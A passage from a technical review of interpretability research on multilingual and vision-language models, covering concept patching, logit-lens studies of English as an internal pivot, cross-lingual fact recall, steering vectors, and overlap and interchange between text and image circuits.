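Patching in a concept averaged across languages made the right Chinese word more probable than patching from a single prompt did. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples brought no such gain, so combining languages must have helped. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models. They also patched averaged concepts into prompts that ask for a definition, and the model's definitions were about as good as those it gave for an ordinary word, or better.

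The experiment used simple nouns for things one can draw, and most languages have words for these. It did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The averaging test also can't show what the five states have in common. If the model translated every foreign word into English, the states would still share the English word.

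### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Most large models learn mainly from English text, so it's hard to tell from them whether the shared middle depends on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* investigates this by varying the share of English in the training data. Its four main models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data, and the other four languages split the rest equally.

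The researchers gave each feature a score for how multilingual it is. For a feature f, let A_l(f) be the number of text sequences in language l on which it activates. The share of its activity in that language is

p_l(f) = A_l(f) / (sum of A over all five languages)

and the feature's entropy is

H(f) = −Σ p_l(f) log p_l(f)

where the sum runs over the five languages. After rescaling, the score runs from 0 to 1. A feature that activates only on French scores 0, and one that activates equally often in all five languages scores 1. If a feature's activity is split evenly between French and English, it scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43. For each layer, the researchers averaged the scores of its features, giving more weight to those that activate more often.

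In all four models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model that the researchers did not train, had a similar pattern. They then trained another 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its scores also rose and then fell, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A model can therefore develop middle layers that are shared across languages without English or any other dominant language.

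The exception was a set of smaller, four-layer models, whose layers all had similar scores. The researchers suggest that the pattern emerges only above a certain model size. But these models were also trained on translated children's stories rather than web text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

A feature with a high entropy score activates in many languages, but it may not have the same meaning in all of them. In the first layers, for example, many features respond mainly to one token but also activate on unrelated tokens in other languages. To limit this problem, the researchers based their main results on the 100 sequences that activated each feature most strongly.

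In one case, a shared feature was present in the model but missing from one language's circuit. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model with 90% English got the answer wrong. Its Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most of the other languages. When the researchers added these features to the residual stream and weakened those that copy "men", the model answered correctly. The later layers could use the features in Arabic, but the model had not activated them strongly enough by itself.

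The study suggests that a small number of features in the final layers control the output language. Some activate on more than half of all tokens in one language and rarely in others. The researchers set one language's features to zero and added those of another, using values from a translated prompt. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but moving it to first place usually took further adjustment. Lindsey and colleagues had changed Haiku's output language by editing early features. These findings are compatible because the late features depend on early features and on the tokens themselves.

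The study also reports that features specific to other languages overlap by 77% to 84% with those specific to English, and interprets this as convergence on English. These figures are hard to reconcile with its definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can therefore be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences are in each.

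### Is the shared middle English?

A model that could develop language-neutral middle layers might still use English in them when most of its training data is English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the Llama 2 models, whose training data was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into scores for every token, as the model normally does only after the last layer. These scores show which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

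When the 80-layer version translated a French or German word into Chinese, the lens showed no clear prediction in the first 40 layers. In layers 41 to 70, it gave the English word, such as "flower", a higher probability than the Chinese word. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The English word also appeared before the Chinese one when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

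The lens can only detect the part of the residual stream that affects the scores of output tokens, so this result does not by itself show that the model translates through English. Wendler and colleagues measured the size of this part on a scale where a typical token's own vector would score 100%. It stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. If the middle layers simply held the vector for "flower", it should have been much higher. The researchers conclude that the model works with concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts are closer to English than to other languages.

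Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya was trained on the widest range of languages, which may explain its low figure. Schut and colleagues suggest that larger models also rely less on English, but Aya has the lowest figure with only half as many parameters as Llama.

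The result also depended on the type of word. As Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers, but no English equivalents appeared for "du" and "le". In general, English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for prepositions and articles. If the model composed the sentence in English and then translated it, we would expect the prepositions and articles to appear in English too.

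Schut and colleagues' main causal evidence comes from steering. They used example sentences in each of the five languages to build vectors that push a model towards a topic, such as animals. English vectors were generally the most effective, even when the model was writing in one of the other four languages. They argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the model's internal space were language-neutral.

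This doesn't necessarily follow, because a model that understands English best may produce less noisy representations of English sentences, and a less noisy vector would steer better even in a neutral space. Dumas and colleagues' averaging result suggests that such noise matters. Researchers could check by averaging the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors for a topic. If the average worked as well as the English vector, the advantage of English would probably be due to noise. If English still did clearly better, the space would be harder to call neutral.

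Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits either view. They blended the internal states for "The capital of Canada is" and its translation, and the model still gave the right capital about as often as before. Only the language of the answer changed, with a tendency towards English.

Lindsey and colleagues offer an explanation for that tendency. In Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" connect more directly to the English output words than to those of other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features. English is therefore the default output of a shared representation. This would also explain why English appears in the logit lens, which skips the later layers that would select another language, but the explanation doesn't cover why English vectors steer the model best.

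*When Language Shapes Thought* takes a third position, that models depend internally on the language of the prompt. The 2025 study found that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. But this evidence is behavioural, and translating a question can lose information before the model processes it, so the result is weak evidence about the middle layers.

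English words with two meanings would allow a more direct test. French has "printemps" for the season and "ressort" for the metal coil, but English uses "spring" for both. If a model translated French into German through the English word alone, swapping the internal states for the two French words should not change the German answer. If the swap changed "Frühling" (the season) to "Feder" (the coil), the middle layers must hold more than the English word. That result would rule out the strongest version of the English view, but the model could still be using a set of concepts biased towards English.

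On present evidence, that biased version is the most plausible for models trained mainly on English. It explains both the concepts that remain after averaging and the English words seen with the lens. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the model and the kind of word.

### When a model slips into another language

Language models sometimes switch languages mid-answer without being asked. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) attributes this to poor coordination between two processes. One tracks the intended language, and the other represents the meaning of the answer across languages. The model tends to switch when the second process becomes too influential and weakens the first. Fine-tuning only a very small set of language-related neurons made unintended switches less common.

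This would be expected if meaning and output language were partly separate, since an answer could then keep its meaning but come out in the wrong language. Two other studies describe the failure differently. Nie, Schmid and Schuetze, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, trace it to the final layers, where the transition to the intended language fails. Deng, Wan and colleagues, in *SASFT*, found unusually high values in the features of the language the model switches to. All three accounts may describe the same event, because a weak signal for the intended language would make it easier for another language's features to prevail in the final layers.

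Changing a model's output language by intervening on its neurons is not always reliable. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes forcing Llama-3.1-8B to change languages by deactivating the neurons for the input language and activating those for another. But *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, by Xie, Kim and colleagues, reports that such interventions on instruction-tuned models reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% on average when the prompt named the language to use, and that the effect varied between models and tasks. The interventions sometimes changed the content of the answer too, so the neurons that researchers label as language-specific probably carry some of the meaning.

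## Facts a model recalls in one language but not another

Multilingual models often answer a factual question correctly in English but get it wrong in another language. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" appeared in English in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found that such failures were common in a 13-language test of 10,000 facts about countries.

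A model that recalls a fact in one language but not another may lack the fact when it works in the second language, or it may have the fact but fail to engage the circuit that retrieves it. The model needs to learn a missing fact, but a small change to its internal state might be enough to engage the circuit.

### The stages of recall

In "The capital of France is", the subject is France, the relation is "capital of" and the answer is Paris. Earlier research on English models describes three stages of recall. Early layers first enrich the subject by adding facts about France to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention heads then carry the relation, and later the subject information, to the last token of the prompt. Finally, later layers extract the answer that fits the relation.

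In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested whether these stages carry over to English and ten other languages. They studied XGLM and EuroLLM, which are decoder-only models like GPT and Llama, and mT5, which has a separate encoder that processes the whole prompt before a decoder writes the answer. For each model, they used only facts it recalled correctly and dropped languages with too few of them, such as Japanese for both decoder-only models.

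To look for enrichment, they added noise to the subject's token vectors and then restored the original values of a few layers at a time. Restoring the MLPs at the subject's last token helped recover the answer in the early layers of EuroLLM and throughout mT5's encoder. XGLM had no such early stage, even in English. In all three models, information about the subject reached the last token mainly in the later layers, as in English models.

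The extraction stage differed more. In GPT-2 XL, an English model, attention did most of the extraction. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the MLPs also extracted answers in most languages, although attention still did most of it in English.

### When the output language arrives

Fierro and colleagues then used patching to find when the last token receives the relation and the output language. They copied the residual stream at the last token of an English prompt into the same layer of a run in another language. For example, they might copy it from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, such a patch often produced the capital in Spanish, "París". At those layers, the last token therefore already encoded the relation but not yet the output language.

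Other prompt pairs had the same relation but different subjects. For example, a patch might go from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "England's capital is". At somewhat later layers, this kind of patch tended to change the answer from "Londres" to "London". The last token now specified English as well as the relation, but the subject still came from the Spanish prompt. The last token contained the answer itself only at even later layers.

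Dumas and colleagues found that, in translation prompts, the model settles the output language before the concept. In recall, the model also settles the language before the answer, but it takes an additional step first, working out what the question asks for.

An English last-token state can also extract the right answer from a subject in a Spanish prompt, so the two languages must represent subjects and relations in compatible ways. But the experiment used only cases where the model recalled the fact correctly, so it can't show which stage fails when a model gets the answer wrong.

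In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same depth, in decoder layers 15 to 21 and 15 to 19 respectively. Patches rarely changed the relation without also changing the language. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two arrive at similar depths because mT5's decoder has access to the encoder's final output at every layer, so it does not have to collect them at different times. They could not determine whether mT5 represents the relation and the language separately.

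### Disabling the English recall heads

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed recall in Llama-3.2-3B in *Paths Not Taken*. They wrote 477 facts as unfinished sentences in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, covering ten relations such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. The model gave the right next word for only 21.3% of the non-English prompts. When it was right, the logit lens usually showed the answer in English, around layer 21 of 28, before showing it in the prompt's language.

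For each relation, the researchers used activation patching on correct English answers to find the five most important attention heads. The heads differed between relations, such as the language of a book and the class of an animal. The researchers then ablated each relation's five heads while the model processed non-English prompts. Ablation clearly hurt performance on prompts the model had answered correctly, but on those it had answered incorrectly, there was little or no effect on the logit of either the model's answer or the correct one.

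The result for correct answers is good evidence that languages share these heads, because heads identified only from English prompts were also necessary in other languages. Lu and colleagues interpret the result for wrong answers as a failure to engage the heads. But the heads would also have no effect if they were working normally and there was no fact for them to extract. Wrong English answers would be a useful control. If ablation had little effect on those too, the finding would be about errors in general, not language.

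The researchers also found a weakness earlier in the process. At layer 16, the logit lens showed the relation, such as "religion", as the top prediction at the last token in 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of non-English ones. The recall heads may therefore receive a weaker signal about the relation in other languages.

### Two vectors that improve recall

Lu and colleagues distinguished errors in recall from errors in translating the answer. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English word was the top prediction at layer 21, so the model seemed to have failed only at translation. This share depends heavily on the layer tested, and would be 12% at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26.

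They built a steering vector for each kind of error. For translation, they gave the model prompts that asked it to translate the answers directly, which it did correctly 56.1% of the time. They then calculated

translation vector = (average state on translation prompts) − (average state on recall prompts)

where each state is the residual stream at the last token. They added the vector at layer 21 during recall, to push the model towards the neurons it uses for direct translation.

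To make the recall vector, they put five worked examples before each training question and averaged the last-token states over all relations and languages. They doubled this vector and added it at layer 3 when the model answered new questions without examples. When they used both vectors, they also doubled the translation vector and added it at layer 25.

These are the percentages of correct answers on test questions:

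| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| All non-English | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Accuracy outside English roughly doubled. A vector averaged over many questions can't contain the answer to a particular one, so the model must already have stored most of the facts it recovered, though some correct answers were lucky guesses at common ones. Ablating the English recall heads also did more damage once the recall vector was in place, which suggests the vector works partly through those heads. These results are much better evidence for an access problem than the ablation of wrong answers alone.

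However, the recall vector also raised English accuracy by 11 points, so it does more than repair a failure specific to other languages. The worked examples used to build it show the model that a short answer should come next. Without them, a model might continue "The frog is biologically classified as a" with another sensible word, which would count as an error even if the model had learned that frogs are amphibians. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than the vector, and fine-tuning gave higher overall accuracy than the two vectors combined.

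### Questions that require two facts

To name the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, a model has to recall that she is American and then that the US capital is Washington. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered correctly in English but said "Toronto" in Italian. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and searched for circuits on 100 questions.

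The researchers worked backwards from the answer, as in path patching, but estimated each effect with attribution patching. For important attention heads, they also traced the components that made the head attend to a particular token. They used GPT-4o to describe each neuron based on the words it promotes and the texts that activate it most, then grouped neurons with similar meanings.

Many important neurons were the same in several languages, including one for the United States and one for Washington, D.C. Of the ten most important heads, 70% were common to English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Faris question, one shared head picked up the neurons for the United States in English but those for Canada in Italian. When the researchers amplified the United States neurons and suppressed the Canada neurons, the model answered "Washington" in Italian.

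Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the facts but its heads route information to the wrong place. The intervention does not establish this, because it gives the model the answer to the first half of the question. It shows that the model can recall in Italian that Washington is the capital of the United States, but not that it could have recalled Faris's citizenship. The original answer contains a second error, since Toronto is not the capital of Canada.

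The researchers then fine-tuned only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. Japanese accuracy rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the average over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised Japanese accuracy to 22.4% but cut English accuracy from 23.0% to 12.3%. It also cut accuracy on an English general-knowledge test from 74.7% to 6.1%, whereas fine-tuning only the 40 heads left it at 74.1%.

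The method therefore does little harm, but it's less clear that it repairs the circuit. Training the 100 least important heads also raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds of the gain. English improved by 4.4 points, more than any other language except Japanese, so the gap between English and the average of the other seven languages grew from 8.8 to 10.0 points. The training narrowed the gap for Japanese, but otherwise it seems mostly to have made the model better at two-step questions in general.

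Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, took more care to rule out missing facts. They kept a question only if the model could answer each half separately in the same language. On these questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right final answer 35% of the time in English and 30% to 35% in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, so English had little advantage once the model had both facts. The advantage was larger in Qwen 2.5 72B, at 41% in English against 25% to 33% in the other languages, although the set of questions differed between languages.

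Kim and colleagues looked for heads that matter when the model has to work out the intermediate answer, such as "United States", but not when the prompt supplies it. In Llama, they found 70 such heads common to all five languages, and 8 to 31 more for each language other than English. The language-specific sets hardly overlapped, partly because the method removed the common heads before searching for language-specific ones.

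Doubling the output of the common heads corrected 37% to 52% of the questions that Llama had answered correctly in English but not in the other language. In Qwen, it corrected 12% to 35%. Doubling the output of random heads corrected only 10% and 5% on average, respectively. The failures can't be due to missing facts, because the model could recall both facts in the language of the question. They don't seem to be due to inactive heads either, since the output of the common heads was about as strong in failed runs as in successful ones. The heads may have been sending the wrong information, or later layers may have made too little use of it.

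Models have less trouble when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), Gemma-3-27B-Instruct had to combine facts from two documents. It scored 44.9 on average when both were in the language of the question, 45.2 when only the first was in another language, and 42.1 when only the second was. Putting the second document in another language lowered the score more for English questions, from 56.1 to 48.6.

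### Whether the fact is missing

The case for an access problem depends partly on which failures researchers examine. Wang and colleagues studied facts that Llama 2 and BLOOM recalled correctly in English but not in another language. The right answer rose in the ranking through the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only near the end. Lu and colleagues placed most failures earlier, but they also included facts their model couldn't recall in English. The model failed on 39% of the facts in English and about 80% in the other languages, so nearly half of the non-English failures could involve facts it also couldn't recall in English. The evidence therefore supports the access explanation well for facts a model can recall in English, but researchers can't assume it holds for the rest.

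A model that recalls a fact in English may still give a wrong answer in another language because it lacks the vocabulary. When Lu and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B to translate the answers, it failed on 44% of them, in some cases possibly because it had not learned the word in the other language. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid translation errors by replacing the last few layers with a linear map, fitted for each language on correct answers. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, but most of the errors remained.

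A model can also know a fact but fail to recall it when the subject's name is translated. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Adding the subject's English name to the question improved recall in every model. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 76% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 43% to 56% in the largest OLMo model, which learned mainly from English text. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) closed 60% to 70% of the gap between languages in Gemini 2.0 models by keeping names in the language of the original source.

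Tokenisation may be one reason a model recalls a fact in one language but not another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes worse performance outside English partly to words that the model splits into many tokens, which send a weaker signal to the shared middle layers. But such words also tend to be rare in the training text, and that alone could make recall harder.

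Tokenisation can also distort the scores. In BLOOM, the Chinese words for "South America" and "Antarctica" begin with the same token. The model wrongly placed the Vinson Massif, an Antarctic mountain range, in South America, but checking only the first token would have marked the answer correct. Wang and colleagues therefore checked complete answers.

Some failures may be due to chance. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) found that older models answered paraphrases of the same question inconsistently in English, and even more inconsistently in 45 other languages. A wrong answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

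Piratla and colleagues tested this with repeated sampling. They reasoned that a model without the fact would give answers unrelated to the right one, while a model that had the fact but was unsure would give answers scattered around it. They asked Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 models each question ten times in each language and compared the combined answers. These agreed between languages for an estimated 90% to 95% of the questions, depending on the test. That figure includes questions the models answered correctly in both languages or incorrectly in both, so it doesn't measure the share of failures due to chance. But the differences between languages shrank steadily as the researchers combined more answers, which is hard to explain if the models lacked the facts in one language. One of the two tests used facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, so the models had probably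 learned many of them in that language and could still recall them when asked in others.

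## Text and image versions of one task

Questions in English and Japanese both reach a model as tokens from the same vocabulary, but a picture reaches the decoder of a VLM as vectors from a separate image encoder. Nikankin and colleagues, who ran the banana experiment, wrote a text version and an image version of five tasks and searched for a circuit for each version. They then tested whether parts of one circuit could replace parts of the other.

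### Five paired tasks

Each prompt begins with the data, which is a short text or an image, and ends with a question.

| Task | Data as text | Data as an image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of such objects | How many are of one type? |
| Arithmetic | A calculation with two-digit numbers | The same calculation, black on white | What is the result? |
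| Colour ordering | The colours of four objects in a row | A computer-made scene with four objects | What colour is, say, the third from the left? |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | Which sport, instrument or country? |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A generated picture of the scene | Happy, sad or neutral? |

The researchers discarded generated pictures with the wrong number of objects, and photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball. They tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's decoder began as a text-only model, while Gemma's was trained on images from the start.

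These are the models' accuracies in percent:

| Model and form | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL, text | 79.3 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-VL, images | 70.9 | 67.6 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B, text | 49.3 | 25.7 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 98.3 |
| Pixtral-12B, images | 66.1 | 22.7 | 80.6 | 45.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 89.3 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 98.7 |
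| Gemma-3-12B, images | 73.4 | 87.5 | 46.0 | 66.5 | 92.6 |

Models did better with text than with images in 13 of the 15 cases, and the average gap over all 15 was 12.7 points. Pixtral did better with images at counting and colour ordering.

Models tested in 2026 still do worse when a task uses images in place of text. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing words in a question with pictures of the same things lowered accuracy by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with more, although the gap was smaller in reasoning models. Adding blank white images to the full text changed accuracy by at most 1 point, so the longer input doesn't explain the drop. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models able to transcribe a passage almost perfectly from an image still used it differently from the same passage in text form, so poor reading doesn't fully explain the gap either.

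Nikankin and colleagues found that image circuits were about twice as large as text circuits. They report averages of 15% and 7% of all components, but the sizes they list for individual tasks average about 13% and 5%. The image circuit was larger in 14 of the 15 cases and the same size in the other. Each circuit had a faithfulness between 80% and 95%.

For arithmetic, the researchers scored only the first digit of the answer, because these models write numbers one digit at a time. The circuit for "56 + 14" therefore produces the 7 in 70 and may leave out components that the model needs for the second digit.

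### Overlap at three kinds of position

Nikankin and colleagues compared the data, query and generation parts of the circuits separately because the important components are in different layers at different positions in the prompt.

The last token is easy to match between a text prompt and an image prompt. The question is slightly harder to match because image prompts contain additional special tokens, though its wording barely changes. The researchers mapped the text positions onto the image positions, then did the reverse, and averaged the two overlaps.

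The data positions can't be matched this way because no single image patch corresponds to the word "banana" in a list. A pictured banana may spread over several patches, each of which may also show background or part of a cup. The researchers therefore compared components at these positions only by layer and by number within the layer, ignoring where in the prompt they act. They also calculated overlap separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two, because the neurons would otherwise have dominated the result.

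Normalised overlap, which corrects for chance, was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. The last figure varied between tasks.

The 12% overlap is surprisingly low, given that the question has almost the same words in both versions, but the study doesn't measure how much two circuits for the same version would overlap. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the prompts for a single English task. Li and Subramani found that most of the neurons that matter for one prompt don't matter for the next, so circuits that include single neurons will tend to overlap little.

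In some tasks, the text and image circuits also came from different examples. Factual recall had 1,265 photographs but between 416 and 454 text prompts, depending on the model, because the names had to have a fixed number of tokens. Searching for the text circuit twice, on separate halves of the text prompts, would have shown how much of the low overlap is due to the change from text to images.

### Exchanging parts of the two circuits

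The interchange test checks whether these parts can replace each other. For the query part, Nikankin and colleagues calculate

exchange score = ½ × [F(Dₜ + Qᵢ + Gₜ, text prompts) + F(Dᵢ + Qₜ + Gᵢ, image prompts)]

Here F is faithfulness, and D, Q and G are the components at the data, query and generation positions. The small letters mark whether they come from the text circuit (t) or the image circuit (i). The researchers then rescale the result so that random components score 0 and the unaltered circuits score 1:

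normalised score = (exchange score − random score) / (original score − random score)

Suppose the text circuit's faithfulness falls from 0.84 to 0.80 when it uses the image circuit's query part, and the image circuit's falls from 0.82 to 0.76 when it uses the text circuit's. Averaging across the two circuits gives an original score of 0.83 and an exchange score of 0.78. If random components give 0.33, the normalised score is (0.78 − 0.33)/(0.83 − 0.33), or 0.90, so the exchange has reduced faithfulness only slightly. If exchanging the data parts instead gave an average of 0.35, the normalised score would be only 0.04.

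Exchanging the query or generation parts had little effect on faithfulness, but in every task, exchanging the data parts reduced it to about the level of random components.

The data exchange again had to ignore positions, so the researchers kept each borrowed component active at all data positions. This choice probably doesn't explain why the exchange failed, because it leaves more of the model intact than a position-by-position exchange would, which should have made the test easier to pass.

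### What the exchange can establish

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the query and generation parts are functionally equivalent between text and images. For example, suppose that at the word "banana" in the question, head A belongs to the text circuit and head B to the image circuit. In the ordinary faithfulness test on a text prompt, A computes its output from that prompt, while B's output comes from a contrasting text prompt. The interchange test reverses this, so B uses the original prompt and A's output comes from the contrasting one. No activation moves from an image prompt to a text prompt.

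A good result therefore means that B can support the text task without A. B may not normally do this when A is working, and the two may produce different outputs, since later components might get the same answer from two quite different signals.

The query parts are equivalent in more than how they read the question. In arithmetic, factual recall and sentiment, the prompt and its contrasting prompt ask the same question about different data, so components at the query positions can affect the answer only if they handle information from the data. Exchanging the query parts worked in these tasks too. In counting and colour ordering, a contrasting prompt can ask about a different object or position, so the query parts could be interchangeable there partly because both read the same question.

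The exchange could also succeed because of the few components that the two parts share. Overlap counts every component equally, but a few heads may account for most of the effect while many neurons each contribute a little. If those heads are among the shared 12%, the exchange replaces only minor components.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters continue a sequence of tokens that has already appeared in the prompt. Circuits from prompts with common tokens differed in structure from circuits from prompts with rare ones, but each kind of circuit also worked on the other kind of prompt. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also moved activations between the two kinds of prompt and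 found them interchangeable, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than keeping different components active.

Researchers could test which explanation applies to text and images by repeating the exchange with the shared components ablated. If faithfulness stayed high, the model would have two separate sets of components for the task.

Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits is lenient. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components instead of only those the search had selected. Nikankin and colleagues select components but not connections, so every component in their circuits can still pass information to all the others. A test that also restricted the connections would be harder to pass.

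### Redundancy

Nikankin and colleagues found that the text and image circuits overlap little but can easily be exchanged, which they interpret as redundancy. But a redundant model can have separate circuits for the same task even within one modality, so the low overlap may have little to do with the difference between text and images.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed this with the gift sentences in GPT-2. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Each circuit produced the right name 100% of the time with all other connections set to zero.

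Each circuit can do the task alone, but removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, which is no better than guessing. More than 90% of the other circuit was still in place, so neither circuit is simply a backup for the other.

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differed, while Nikankin and colleagues took the highest-scoring components for each modality. A search penalty on overlap therefore cannot explain the low overlap between the text and image circuits. The model may rely on different members of a redundant set of components depending on the input, so it could be doing the same computation with different components.

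*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) searches for the smallest set of attention heads that preserves a correct count. The sets for pictures and text had no heads in common in 73.58% of cases, which the paper interprets as two different sub-programs. Given the GPT-2 results, this isn't enough to show that the computations differ, because a search for the smallest set has to leave out redundant heads.

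The same study also has behavioural evidence, which is harder to dismiss. Accuracy at counting in text stayed above 50%, while accuracy with pictures fell sharply beyond five objects and approached zero by 15. If both versions used the same counting procedure, one might expect it to handle similar numbers of items in text and pictures. But the gap could also arise because the image encoder fails to represent each object separately in a crowded picture, which would leave the decoder with too little information to count from.

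Nikankin and colleagues would not have seen such a collapse. Their lists and pictures contained seven objects in total, usually of several types, so most answers were probably five or less. They designed the tasks this way because they needed models to perform well above chance in both forms, since a circuit for a task that a model can't do is hard to interpret. For example, they used four objects for colour ordering because accuracy fell sharply with five. Their results therefore apply to tasks that a model can already do from an image, and the two versions may differ more on tasks it can't do.

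Even on these tasks, the models made many errors. Pixtral answered only about a quarter of the arithmetic problems correctly in either text or image form. This low accuracy makes its arithmetic circuits hard to interpret, as it does for sums written in Italian words.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

The three-part split suggests that the model first processes the data, then moves information from it to the question, and then produces an answer at the last token. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual information passes through the question. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the main experiments in InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

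The experiment used pairs of images that give different answers to the same question. For example, a square might be above a circle in one image and below it in the other. The model was run on the first image, but the internal states of the question's tokens were replaced, in all layers, with those from a run on the second. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question tokens the other. If the model gave the second image's answer, the last token must have relied on information that the question tokens had already taken from the image.

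The table shows how often the answer followed the question tokens.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relating one object's position to another's | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locating an object in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

For spatial relations, information goes from the image to the question and then to the last token, as the three-part split suggests. For recognition, it goes directly from the image tokens to the last token. For locating an object, it goes directly to the last token with simple drawings but through the question with natural images, perhaps because the model first has to find the object among others.

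Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the route through the question, although accuracy hardly changed. Paraphrasing the prompt without changing the answer format did not cause this shift.

The five tasks of Nikankin and colleagues may therefore not all use the same route. The sentiment question lists its three possible answers, while the others leave the answer open. If a task uses the direct route, replacing its query part with random components should lower the score only slightly. The normalised score would then be unreliable, because it divides by the small difference between the original and random scores.

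### What a model uses and what it could use

Salazar and colleagues also found that the two routes can replace each other. They gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the question tokens' states with those from a run on the real image. The model chose the correct answer in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and type of image. This included recognition, where it normally does not use the visual information in the question tokens.

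They then blocked the last token's attention to the image. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points in any task and rose slightly in two. Ablation alone would have suggested that the direct route is unimportant for recognition, even though patching had shown that the model normally depends on it. But blocking attention from the question to the image lowered accuracy on spatial relations in natural images by 34.9 points.

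Like other ablation tests, the interchange test disables most of the model and measures what the rest can do, so a swapped-in query part may succeed by using a route that the model would not normally take. The test shows that either set of components can support the task, but it can't show that text and image prompts normally trigger equivalent processes.

### Where in the question the information arrives

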